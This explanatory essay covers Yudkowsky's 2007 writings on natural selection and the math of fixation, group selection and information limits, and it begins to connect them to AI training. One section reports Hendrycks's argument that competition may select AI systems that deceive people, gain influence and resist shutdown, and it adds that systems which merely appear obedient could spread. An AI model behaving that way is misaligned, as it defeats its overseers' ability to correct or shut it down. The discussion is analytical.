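# Yudkowsky's "The Simple Math of Evolution": natural selection as a blind optimizer and the evolution analogy for AI

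## What the 2007 essays say natural selection is

Natural selection is the process by which gene variants that cause more copies of themselves become more common over generations. In November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published a series of essays about it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Most of them deal with biology. He describes natural selection as an optimizer, meaning a process that reliably pushes outcomes toward some measure, and insists that this optimizer has no mind. Near the end of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he recommends the subject as good practice for thinking about other "weird mindish processes that do not work like you do".

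The run opened with *An Alien God* in the first days of November. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* followed on 3 November, an essay on selection's speed limit on 4 November, the essay on group selection on 7 November and *Evolving to Extinction* on 16 November. Most readers now find the essays in *The Simple Math of Evolution*, a sequence of twelve in the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). The sequence adds "An Especially Elegant Evpsych Experiment", from February 2009. It leaves out the speed-limit essay and two other November pieces, one attacking the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and one about people who try to harness selection for their own purposes. LessWrong, which later became the essays' home, has summaries of all three on its *Evolution* page.

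Yudkowsky calls the material "standard Evolutionary Biology 201". He credits the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and a textbook by Dan Graur and Wen-Hsiung Li for the formulas on how fast a variant spreads. He draws most on the American biologist George Williams and his book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) summarise Williams as arguing that biologists should not explain a trait by selection among groups when selection among individuals accounts for it more simply.

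### Fitness and inclusive fitness

A gene variant, or allele, is one of the versions of a gene that members of a species carry at the same place in their DNA. Fitness measures reproductive success. If bearers of a variant leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as non-bearers, the variant has a fitness advantage of 3%. Health and strength contribute to fitness only where they lead to more offspring.

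A variant can also spread through relatives, because relatives often carry copies of it. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both routes: the bearer's own offspring, and the extra offspring of relatives who share the variant. The idea comes from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, a set of university course notes, writes it as

W = d + Σ(i × r)

where d is the effect of a behaviour on the actor's own reproduction, i is its effect on the reproduction of each relative, and r is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for a full sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin. An animal that dies to save two siblings breaks even, since −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. Saving a cousin as well makes the sum positive. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that gives up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. If a unit is worth equally many offspring to either brother, the result is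 −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5, and the gene can spread even though its bearer loses by it.

### An optimizer without a mind

Yudkowsky aims *An Alien God* at people who accept evolution but treat it as a general source of purpose in nature. They know that "helpful" genes become more common, but do not ask whom those genes have to help. He takes the example of the rattlesnake from Williams. A gene for building rattles becomes more common only if rattles somehow lead to more copies of that gene in later generations of rattlesnakes. Perhaps large animals avoid treading on a snake that rattles, or perhaps the rattle draws an attacker's bite away from the head. Many people suppose that the rattle exists to warn them, but the benefit to hikers plays no part in either explanation. No outside agent, which Yudkowsky calls an "Evolution Fairy", looks over the gene pool and promotes the variants that would be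 a good idea.

Evolution is a separate process in each breeding population, which is why Yudkowsky often writes "evolutions" in the plural. Fox genes compete with other fox genes for a place in the next generation of foxes, and rabbit genes compete with other rabbit genes in the same way. This explains why foxes look well designed for catching rabbits, while rabbits look well designed for escaping foxes. A single designer who made both would be like an engineer who builds a toaster with one part to bring current to the coils and another to stop it.

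Selection also doesn't favour a change because it would be useful later. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, and the nerve fibres run out from the front and have to pass back through it, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. An engineer could turn the cells and reroute the nerves in a single revision. But a mutation that turned only the cells would leave the animal blind, and the gene would disappear with it, even if later mutations could have completed a better design.

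Yudkowsky uses elephants to argue that natural selection has no kindness. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. A gene that gave them a quick or painless death would not reduce their number of offspring, since they will have no more calves. But it would not become more common either, because it would leave no more copies than its rivals. There is also nobody to persuade, though a human negotiator would think a painless death an easy concession to win.

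Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that evolution is just a series of accidents. Mutation is random, but which variants leave more copies is not, and a small statistical advantage repeated over millions of years can build an eye. He thinks the theologians who inferred a creator guessed better than the people who believed that mice arose spontaneously from straw, because evolution is "closer to God than it is to pure random entropy". The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same point more precisely in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He notes that a river also sorts its bed, wearing away soft rock and leaving hard, but no one needs a special theory to explain that. Selection explains the appearance of design, he writes, because it works on copies of copies over many generations, and because what grows is the number of copies, whatever a human observer would count as success.

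### When the winning gene harms the population

If only the number of copies counts, a gene can spread even as it harms its population. Yudkowsky's clearest example, in *Evolving to Extinction*, is a segregation distorter. Chromosomes come in pairs, and each member of a pair normally has an even chance of getting into a given sperm cell. A distorter raises its own chance. Yudkowsky describes one on the male sex chromosome of some mice that causes carriers to father only sons, all of them carriers. An ordinary father of four passes his male sex chromosome to two sons on average, while a carrier passes his to four. The distorter therefore doubles its numbers relative to the normal chromosome in each generation. It keeps that advantage as females become scarce, because carriers find mates as often as other males do. At fixation, when the whole population carries the variant, there are no females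 left.

The best-known distorter in mice works differently. Sinervo describes the t-allele, which cannot be on the male sex chromosome because a male can carry two copies of the allele but has only one such chromosome. A male with one copy passes it to 85 to 95% of his sperm. A male with two copies is sterile, so the harm comes from sterile males rather than missing daughters. Yudkowsky seems to have got the mechanism wrong for mice, though his reasoning is sound. Other species do have distorters that skew the sex ratio, and such a distorter can drive a population extinct if no gene arises in time to suppress it.

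The t-allele also shows selection pressures working against each other. Sinervo reports calculations by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that the allele's advantage in sperm should carry it to a frequency of 0.70, but the observed frequency was 0.36. Mice live in small groups, often with only two males. When both males have two copies, the group leaves no young and its t-alleles die out with it. Yudkowsky mentions the suggestion that group selection keeps this gene rare, so he denies only that selection among groups is usually strong enough to matter, not that it happens.

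### Why foxes do not restrain their breeding

Before 1966, a number of serious biologists thought group selection mattered a great deal. Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and others believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. An unrestrained fox leaves more cubs, so restraint looks like a losing strategy for an individual. They proposed that restrained groups would outlast unrestrained ones and send out colonists to take over the empty territory.

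In Yudkowsky's account the idea was possible but very difficult to make work, because the rabbits that a restrained fox leaves uneaten also feed the cubs of unrestrained neighbours. He gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < F_ST

Here C is the cost of restraint to the fox that practises it, measured in lost reproduction, and B is the benefit to the foxes around it. F_ST is near zero when every group has the same genetic mix, and it rises as neighbours become more alike than foxes drawn at random from the whole population. The cost divided by the benefit must be smaller than the degree to which the benefit goes to fellow carriers. Multiplying both sides by B gives C < F_ST × B, which has the same form as Hamilton's sum for relatives. If restraint reduces a fox's offspring by 3% and gives its neighbours a 30% benefit, those neighbours must on average be related to it by more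 than 0.1, which is nearly as close as first cousins.

A simulation that Yudkowsky cites shows how narrow the conditions for group selection can be. Altruism and selfishness both persisted when altruism reduced its bearers' fitness by 3%, wholly altruistic groups were twice as fit as wholly selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20% of those that died. Selfishness took over completely when groups had 50 members or when altruism reduced fitness by 6%. When the benefit of altruism was halved, selfishness gained at least a large majority. If altruism reduces fitness by more than 10%, groups must have only about five members for group selection to work. Foxes seem unlikely to meet such conditions.

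The essay offers less evidence from nature. Yudkowsky says observation settled the dispute, since the predators did not restrain themselves and predator and prey populations crash all the time, but he admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about. His decisive result comes from a laboratory.

### Wade's flour beetles

In 1976 Michael Wade published an experiment on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He kept many separate populations and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one treatment he took the founders of the next round from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. A control series had no selection between populations, so only selection among individuals could act on it.

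Over nine intervals, the control populations fell from more than 200 adults to near 50, a decline that Wade attributed to individual selection. After nine rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small ones averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The lines had begun to separate within three or four generations. The high lines did not end up larger than the starting populations, but they avoided most of the controls' decline, which means that selection between groups had counteracted strong pressure toward smaller populations.

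Yudkowsky reports only the low lines. He writes that the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to breed less, and that this was "of course" what selecting for small groups would produce.

Wade's results were more complicated. When he pooled the low lines and measured them on traits that ought to affect population size, they did as well as the controls or better, although they contained far fewer adults. He found the explanation only when he looked at the populations individually, because they differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that a population can become small in many ways and that the lines had done so in different ways. He reports no special appetite for female larvae. Like Yudkowsky, Goldsby and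 colleagues say that cannibalism was higher where small groups bred, but it was one response among several.

This weakens the essay's version of the lesson. Some lines came to lay fewer eggs, which is close to the restrained breeding that Yudkowsky says such selection would not produce. The high lines fit his account even less well, since Goldsby and colleagues report less cannibalism in them. A more modest lesson survives. Someone who selects for a number gets whatever heritable change moves it, and the variety in Wade's low lines supports this better than a uniform turn to cannibalism would have. Eating the young meets the criterion as well as laying fewer eggs does, and the criterion does not favor the solution a human would find attractive. Yudkowsky also claims that the group selectionists went wrong because they began from a picture of nature in harmony and then looked for reasons.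 That may be true, but he quotes nothing from them to show it.

### The reply from defenders of group selection

Yudkowsky concedes that group selection later revived "in drastically different form", as a matter of population structure that any correct calculation has to include. Its defenders claim much more for it. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, writing for ProSocial World, argues that the early models made group selection look weak because they assumed simple genes for altruism or selfishness. On that assumption, groups differ only as much as their genes do, and large groups differ little. Wilson argues that real group traits arise from interactions, which can magnify small initial differences. He and a student, William Swenson, tested this by adding six grams of slurry from one thoroughly mixed source to each of a set of pots of sterilised soil. The pots still diverged. Over repeated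 rounds, soil taken from under the largest plants and soil taken from under the smallest came to affect plant growth differently.

Wilson's favourite case is an experiment on laying hens by William Muir of Purdue University. Muir first bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Egg production fell, because these hens did well by attacking their cage-mates. Yudkowsky used this half of the story in his November 2007 essay on harnessing selection, which the later collection omits. Muir then bred from all the hens in the most productive cages. Between the second and sixth generations, deaths fell from 68% to 8.8% and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237, according to Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*. The caged birds were sisters, so a critic can call this kin selection. Wilson answers that they were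 sisters under both methods, so kinship cannot explain the difference in results.

Marín and colleagues, including Wade, searched the literature through 2024 and found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, 180 of them experiments and 100 from natural populations. Evidence for multilevel selection therefore exists, but the review is weaker evidence about which level is usually stronger. By "support" the reviewers mean only that a study measured selection at different levels, and in some of the studies individual selection was stronger. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) also acknowledges that studies that found no group effect may have gone unpublished. Field studies often detect selection without showing that the population evolved as a result. *Multilevel selection on individual and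 group social behaviour in the wild*, which analyzes 19 years of data on a wild mammal, found selection at both levels but did not show that the animals had evolved in response.

Pinker objects to a narrower claim, that selection could build an innate tendency to sacrifice oneself for unrelated members of a group. Any immigrant or mutant that favoured itself would displace such a tendency. He does not consider a worker bee that dies defending the hive a counterexample, because the queen she protects carries copies of the same genes.

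Some of this disagreement is about which question to ask. Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies of the models, distinguish the level at which selection acts from the level at which adaptations are found, and point out that evidence of selection at one level does not establish that there are adaptations at that level. Yudkowsky's strongest statement, in *Evolving to Extinction*, is about adaptations. He says no one has found a complex adaptation that makes sense only as a way to preserve a species. Marín and colleagues counted studies without requiring them to show anything of that kind.

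## How fast natural selection works and how much it can maintain

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection is simple enough for biologists to calculate how slow it is. He gives two formulas, one for the time a useful gene variant takes to spread through a population and one for the chance that it spreads at all. Both depend on the selection coefficient s, the variant's fitness advantage written as a decimal (0.03 for a 3% advantage).

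### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Suppose that one member of a population of N carries a new variant. The odds of carrying it, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, start at about 1/N. Carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring, so the odds grow by that factor in every generation. When only one member is left without the variant, the odds have reached about N. They have therefore grown by a factor of N², and the number of generations t follows from

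(1 + s)^t = N²

Taking logarithms gives t = 2 ln(N) / ln(1 + s). For small s, ln(1 + s) is almost equal to s, which leaves Yudkowsky's formula:

t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A variant with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. In a population of 500,000 it takes only 875, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. The size of the advantage matters much more. A variant with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's figure for humans in hunter-gatherer times, or nearly 70,000 years at 25 years per generation.

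The variant takes half of this time to reach half the population. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a market, where investors notice a business that earns 20% a year and competitors copy it. But a gene can spread only through the offspring of its carriers.

The formula assumes that the variant's advantage stays constant and that one copy is enough to confer it. A recessive variant, which helps only those who inherit it from both parents, spreads far more slowly at first because hardly anyone has two copies while it is rare.

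### The chance that it spreads at all

Most useful variants disappear soon after they arise, because their few carriers happen to die young or have no children. Yudkowsky takes the formula for the survivors from a 1927 paper by Haldane. Let p be the chance that the descendants of a single copy never die out. Each copy leaves 1 + s copies on average, with the actual number varying at random. The line ends only if the lines of all those copies end, which for the usual model of random variation (a Poisson distribution) gives

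1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s and p are small, expanding the right-hand side reduces this to sp ≈ p²/2, and so

p ≈ 2s

A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has about a 6% chance of reaching fixation. This chance doesn't depend on population size because the mutation is most likely to disappear in the first few generations, when only a handful of copies exist no matter how large the population is.

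The approximation fails for large advantages. A mutation that gave its bearers ten times as many offspring would have s = 9 and a "probability" of 18. It also fails in small populations, where a variant can reach fixation by luck alone. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later gave a formula that covers this case too:

p = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here N is the number of copies of the gene in the population. If Ns is large and s is small, the probability of fixation is close to 2s. As s approaches zero, it approaches 1/N, the probability for a variant with no effect on fitness.

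A lost mutation can occur again, but usually only after many generations. In a population of a million with an error rate of 10^-8 per DNA base per generation, a particular base changes about once every hundred generations. Each new copy has a 6% chance of spreading, so it takes about 17 attempts, or some 1,700 generations, before one succeeds. That is longer than the roughly 920 generations the successful copy then takes to spread.

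### Parts that depend on each other

Complex adaptations evolve even more slowly. Yudkowsky imagines a variant A that is useful by itself and a variant B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one carrier in a hundred, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10%. B therefore has little chance of spreading until A is common. If each later variant depends on the one before it, and each step takes a thousand generations, an adaptation with many parts takes millions of years.

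The steps can overlap more than this suggests, since B has half its full advantage once half the population has A. Variants that do not depend on each other can also spread at the same time, so the formula for one variant does not limit a species' total change.

A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's ability to design one part in anticipation of another, change several parts together, learn from a single test, and work out where a problem lies. People can also publish the result, whereas foxes gain nothing when snakes evolve a new venom. He admits he doesn't know how human brains do all this. The contrast is persuasive for mechanisms with many interdependent parts, but he supports only the evolutionary side with calculations.

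### The 25-megabyte bound

The next day, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to go further by calculating how much useful information a genome could hold before copying errors destroyed it as fast as selection could repair it.

Yudkowsky measured selection in bits, where one bit eliminates half the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and two of them survive to breed, selection has reduced eight possibilities to one, which is three bits. For mammals he assumed roughly one bit per generation, as when two of four children breed. Selection on all the variants in the gene pool has to fit within that one bit.

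Yudkowsky combined this with the geneticists' rule of "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills disappears with its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Each takes one death to remove, so a minor gene needs as much selection to protect it as a vital one. At an error rate of 10^-8 per base, a genome with 10^8 meaningful bases gets about one harmful error each time it is copied, and Yudkowsky thought that one bit of selection could remove no more than that. Each base holds two bits, so 10^8 bases come to 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so this limit implied that about 97% of them were junk.

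Yudkowsky then wrote a program to check the argument. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, whose genes were a random mixture of the parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a 10% chance of error at each position, he expected selection to maintain 10 bits, but it maintained 20. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a range of error rates. The amount of information maintained was proportional to the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate quadrupled it. In a run with a genome of 1,000 positions and an error rate of 0.005, about 947 positions stayed correct, compared with the limit of about 200 implied by Yudkowsky's argument.

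The flaw is that one death can remove many harmful mutations at once. Suppose the average animal carries 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. If the half of the population with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 92 on average, eight fewer than before. Sexual reproduction then mixes the survivors' genes and restores much of the variation, so selection can repeat this. In general, selection can remove a number of mutations proportional to the square root of the number of meaningful bases, G, while copying adds a number proportional to uG, where u is the error rate. The two balance when G is proportional to 1/u². For u = 10^-8, that is around 10^16 bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. When another reader changed the program to asexual reproduction, the amount of information selection could maintain was again inversely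 proportional to the error rate.

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, which he said he had calculated himself. He kept the claims he had taken from others. He still thought an average of about one bit per generation fit the observed pace of evolution, and he saw no reason to think dogs are more complex than dinosaurs. Wei Dai replied that a shortage of useful mutations could explain these facts equally well.

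The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had pointed out in the same discussion that the bound was testable, since it implied that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans appear to exceed that limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik's *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) cites an estimate that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome, which is about 250 million bases, or two and a half times the limit. Yudkowsky's broader guess that most human DNA does little has held up better, although many weakly selected bases could together hold a good deal of information even if selection on each one were undetectable.

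### Worden against MacKay

The figure of one bit per generation, which Yudkowsky kept, is also disputed. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He argues that if each mating pair has n offspring on average, the genetic information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. He measures this information by how narrowly a species has settled on particular traits. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit of information about eye colour than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He uses the limit to argue that human brains contain at most a few percent more design information than those of other primates.

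The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. Without sex, it gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, it gains on the order of √G, for the same reason that one death can remove many mutations. Worden points out that if the human genome is taken as 10^8 bits, MacKay's formula would allow a gain of 10,000 bits per generation.

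Worden objects to treating fitness as a sum of good bits. He thinks it is more like a product, in which a single zero makes the whole result zero. Many enzymes have to work together in a chain of reactions, for example, and an eye or a brain fails if one essential connection is wrong. In another of his examples, a new adaptation needs 40 bits and gives a 20% advantage. If it evolves in ten steps, each giving a 2% advantage, it takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

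The example is weaker than it looks because it follows one adaptation, while MacKay's result depends on many variants spreading at once. The objection about products is only partly right. If each gene changes fitness by a small percentage, multiplying the effects still lets good variants accumulate independently, much as in MacKay's model. Strict interdependence, where a variant is useless without its partners, would prevent this, and Worden is right that MacKay leaves it out. Worden concedes that his 1995 mathematics was not rigorous and that he cannot rule out some overlooked complication.

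### What population geneticists found later

Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, asked how much information selection could put into a single genome. He imagines Alice, a geneticist in prison, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies to breed for many generations and then releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its DNA. The length of the longest message she could reliably send is the amount of information selection can maintain against mutation. In a simplified model, this maximum grows as 1/u² with sex, as in Wei Dai's simulations, but only as log(N)/u without it.

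Alice does best with a very long genome in which selection influences each position only slightly. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many symbols so that no single error destroys it. Aaronson had suggested such a code as a possible way around Yudkowsky's bound, but thought evolution was unlikely to have found one. The inverse-square result also holds only if the population is larger than about 1/(4u), which is 25 million animals at the mammalian error rate.

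Hledík and colleagues treated smaller populations and proved a general limit on how fast information can accumulate. They measure it by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This allows a rate up to about N times higher than the early limits, but only if selection on each gene is weak. If breeders let only the carriers of a new variant reproduce, they fix it in one generation at great cost, and they gain one bit for each unit of C. Weak selection tilts a process that chance was already driving, and can gain up to N bits for the same cost. The early results were so strict because they left out this role of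 chance.

With an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors gained information this fast for long, since some selection was surely strong and some of it reversed earlier gains. The formula gives a maximum, so a low observed rate would be consistent with it.

They reach a similar conclusion about maintenance. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 variable sites maintained 88 bits, about 50 times as much per unit of C as strong selection on single sites could have done. Fitness was a product of small effects, so multiplying effects does not by itself bring back the old limits. But links between genes and strict interdependence can make maintenance harder, and how much information a real genome can maintain is still an open question. The older limits remain relevant to asexual populations.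 For sexual species, one bit per generation may describe the usual pace, but it is not a mathematical limit.

### What cumulative selection requires

Yudkowsky's claim about which things can evolve at all does not depend on the disputed limit. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, another of the 2007 essays, he starts from an equation by the American geneticist George Price:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

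Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose half of a population is 170 cm tall and half is 180 cm, the taller half has 3% more offspring, and children exactly match their parents' height. The average height rises by about 0.07 cm in one generation. If the two groups differed by only a millimetre, it would rise by a hundredth as much. If a gene led its bearer to save the entire species, that act would not make the gene more common, because everyone would benefit equally. The simple form of the equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents, and needs a correction when they do not.

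Perry Metzger, who took part in the same online discussions about the future as Yudkowsky, argued that selection pressure exists wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky disagrees with this argument because he thinks complex adaptations need much more. The competitors must copy themselves, and must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and later generations must inherit them very accurately. New members must often replace a large part of the population, and all of this must continue for many generations.

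Companies compete and go bankrupt, but a spin-off may resemble its parent only loosely, and few companies have a long line of descendants. People design most of a company's complex features, and bankruptcy then removes some of those designs. Yudkowsky also argues that selection would have almost no variation to use among tiny self-copying machines if their builders encrypted the instructions so that any copying error scrambled them completely.

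Metzger had already disputed one of these conditions in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* (Metzger, 2004), where he replied that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their lifespan and still evolve. A reader of the 2007 essay made the more practical objection that if one self-copying machine lost the circuit that stops it from copying, its descendants could multiply out of control after a single step of selection. Yudkowsky's conditions explain where complex adaptations come from, but a simple change can also be dangerous.

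### Whether AI systems will evolve

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. He relied on three conditions from Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. Hendrycks expects economic competition to satisfy all three, with developers copying and adapting the systems that do best. He fears this will favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and resist being shut down.

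The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that selection can act on nonliving things, but doubt that it must make them selfish. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Domestication meets Lewontin's conditions, since breeders choose among varying animals with heritable traits, yet it has produced docile dogs. Developers can likewise select for obedience and discard systems that behave aggressively. The more that people with foresight guide the process, the less it resembles selection in the wild.

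Yudkowsky's longer list of conditions gives this reply some support. Software can be copied almost perfectly, but engineers make most of the large changes between one AI system and the next, and there have been few generations, so blind selection has had little time to build a complex drive for self-preservation. The weakness of the comparison with domestication is that developers can select only on what they observe. Price's equation applies to any trait that correlates with being copied, and a system that only appears obedient may be copied as readily as one that is obedient. When Wade selected for small beetle populations, the beetles became less numerous in several ways he had not specified.

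Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems came to reproduce without human supervision and competed with each other for resources, selection could favour selfish traits and put human societies in grave danger. They disagree with him mainly over whether people will keep control of which systems get copied. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control, but we can't tell from the biology whether it will.

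## Why evolved creatures do not aim at fitness, and what this was taken to show about AI

Natural selection can shape an animal for fitness without making it care about fitness. Yudkowsky argues this in two essays from November 2007, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter*. The first takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who in 1992 described organisms as adaptation-executers. In their account, organisms carry out responses that evolved in their ancestors and do not calculate what would maximize their own fitness.

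Yudkowsky's main example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago both were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. In rich countries both are now cheap, but people like them as much as ever. Yudkowsky exaggerates when he says that nobody who deliberately aimed at fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving, since one cookie does little harm and sharing it may win a friend. But someone with that aim would stop overeating once it reduced their chances of having children.

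### Cause, shape, consequence and meaning

Yudkowsky explains why the taste persists by separating four things that people confuse when they use the word "purpose". The cause of a screwdriver is its designer's idea of turning screws. Its shape is its physical form. Its consequences may include a cut hand, and its meaning depends on who holds it, since a murderer may use it as a weapon and a child may use it as a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself, so a Phillips screwdriver does not adjust itself to fit a flat-head screw.

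The cause of a taste bud is a long history in which people who liked sugar ate it and had children, until the whole population carried the gene variant. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuits, which make the eater want similar food again. The consequence today may be weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children, the opposite of its effect on the eater's ancestors. The meaning of eating chocolate is up to the eater. Yudkowsky likes it, and would be content to redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

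### Why selection produced many drives

In principle, an intelligent animal could want only fitness. It would not need hunger, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would have no use for contraception. Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any computational system could contain such a goal. Yudkowsky thinks one could, and in *Thou Art Godshatter* he asks why selection did not produce such an animal.

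His answer is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal cannot work out that fat eaten in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. But if animals that enjoy fat leave more offspring, the enjoyment spreads. The animal can learn from the reward because it comes soon after eating, even though the link between eating and reproduction can be long and indirect. A companion essay, summarised by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, likewise contrasts brains, which learn much faster, with DNA, which changes in response to actual consequences, including ones too complicated for the animal to understand.

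When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the rewards they already wanted. Replacing these wants with the single goal of fitness would have required many coordinated changes to the brain, which selection cannot make at once. It would also have required an accurate concept of inclusive fitness, which biologists developed only in the twentieth century. For example, an animal that tried to maximize its fitness without knowing how helping unrelated individuals can benefit the helper would have done badly.

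Humans therefore ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", among them food, sex, status, curiosity and love for their children. Each desire was a proxy for fitness because the two were correlated in past conditions. People kept wanting sex after contraception separated it from reproduction. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that do aim at fitness. He is glad this has not happened, because he has the human desires and values them.

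### The chess-program objection

A reader of the first essay objected that the distinction confuses how something works with why it works that way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, yet people naturally say that it maximized its expected chances of winning. He argued that organisms likewise maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations, and that when they fail in a new environment, it is because their expectations are out of date.

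Other readers replied that Deep Blue represented possible positions, scored them and chose among them. Animals may compare foods or mates, but they do not compare expected numbers of descendants. If "maximizing expected fitness" describes even a person who deliberately has no children, it describes anything a person might do.

The objection is right that both descriptions can be true of the same behaviour, but they imply different behaviour once the creature learns that a proxy has failed. If a maximizer has a false belief, correcting the belief changes what it does. People who use contraception have no false belief to correct, because they use it to prevent pregnancy. Contraception is an imperfect example, since having fewer children and looking after them better can sometimes increase fitness. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a clearer one in *Willpower, Human and Machine*.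 He wants children, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, which would spread his genes much further.

### The study of imagined grief

The collection offers one quantitative study in support of the distinction, *Human Grief* by Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), which Yudkowsky discusses in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*. The researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine a parent losing two sons or two daughters of different ages in a car accident, and to say which death the parent would grieve for more. From these choices they calculated a grief score for each of ten ages: one day, and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years.

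They compared the scores with reproductive value, roughly the number of children that a person of a given age can still expect to have. Reproductive value rises during childhood, because older children are more likely to survive to adulthood, and falls as the childbearing years pass. Imagined grief rose until just before adolescence and then fell. Its correlation with the reproductive value of women among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, was 0.92, but its correlation with Canadian reproductive value was only 0.64.

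Yudkowsky concludes that parental grief is not even unconsciously about reproductive value, because otherwise it would have adjusted to Canadian conditions. He thinks it evolved under conditions like those of the !Kung and simply continues. He also defends using imagined grief, because the fear of losing a child makes a parent protect it. Littlefield and Rushton had already studied real loss in *When a Child Dies* (1986), using ratings by 263 bereaved parents.

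The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky gives the sample size as 221, but each correlation compares two curves at only ten ages. If these were ten independent observations, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung and 0.02 to 0.91 for the Canadians. Neighbouring ages have similar values on both curves, so the real uncertainty is greater. Any two curves that rise in childhood and fall in adulthood will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The correlations were also high when the researchers separated respondents and children by sex, but these comparisons used the same ten ages.

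The biology has problems too. The !Kung are a single modern people whom cattle farmers had pushed onto poorer land, so they may not resemble earlier hunter-gatherers. Reproductive value also leaves out how much care a child still needs, which should affect how parental feeling evolves. One reader said that even if grief has not adjusted to modern birth rates, it may respond to other things that affect a child's prospects. Yudkowsky agreed that it might, and said he was denying only that parents have reproductive value in mind as a motive. The examples of sugar and contraception support that claim better than the grief study does.

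### From selection to gradient descent

The analogy with AI depends on how developers train a model. A modern AI model contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a measure of error, often called the loss, and use gradient descent to reduce it in small steps:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

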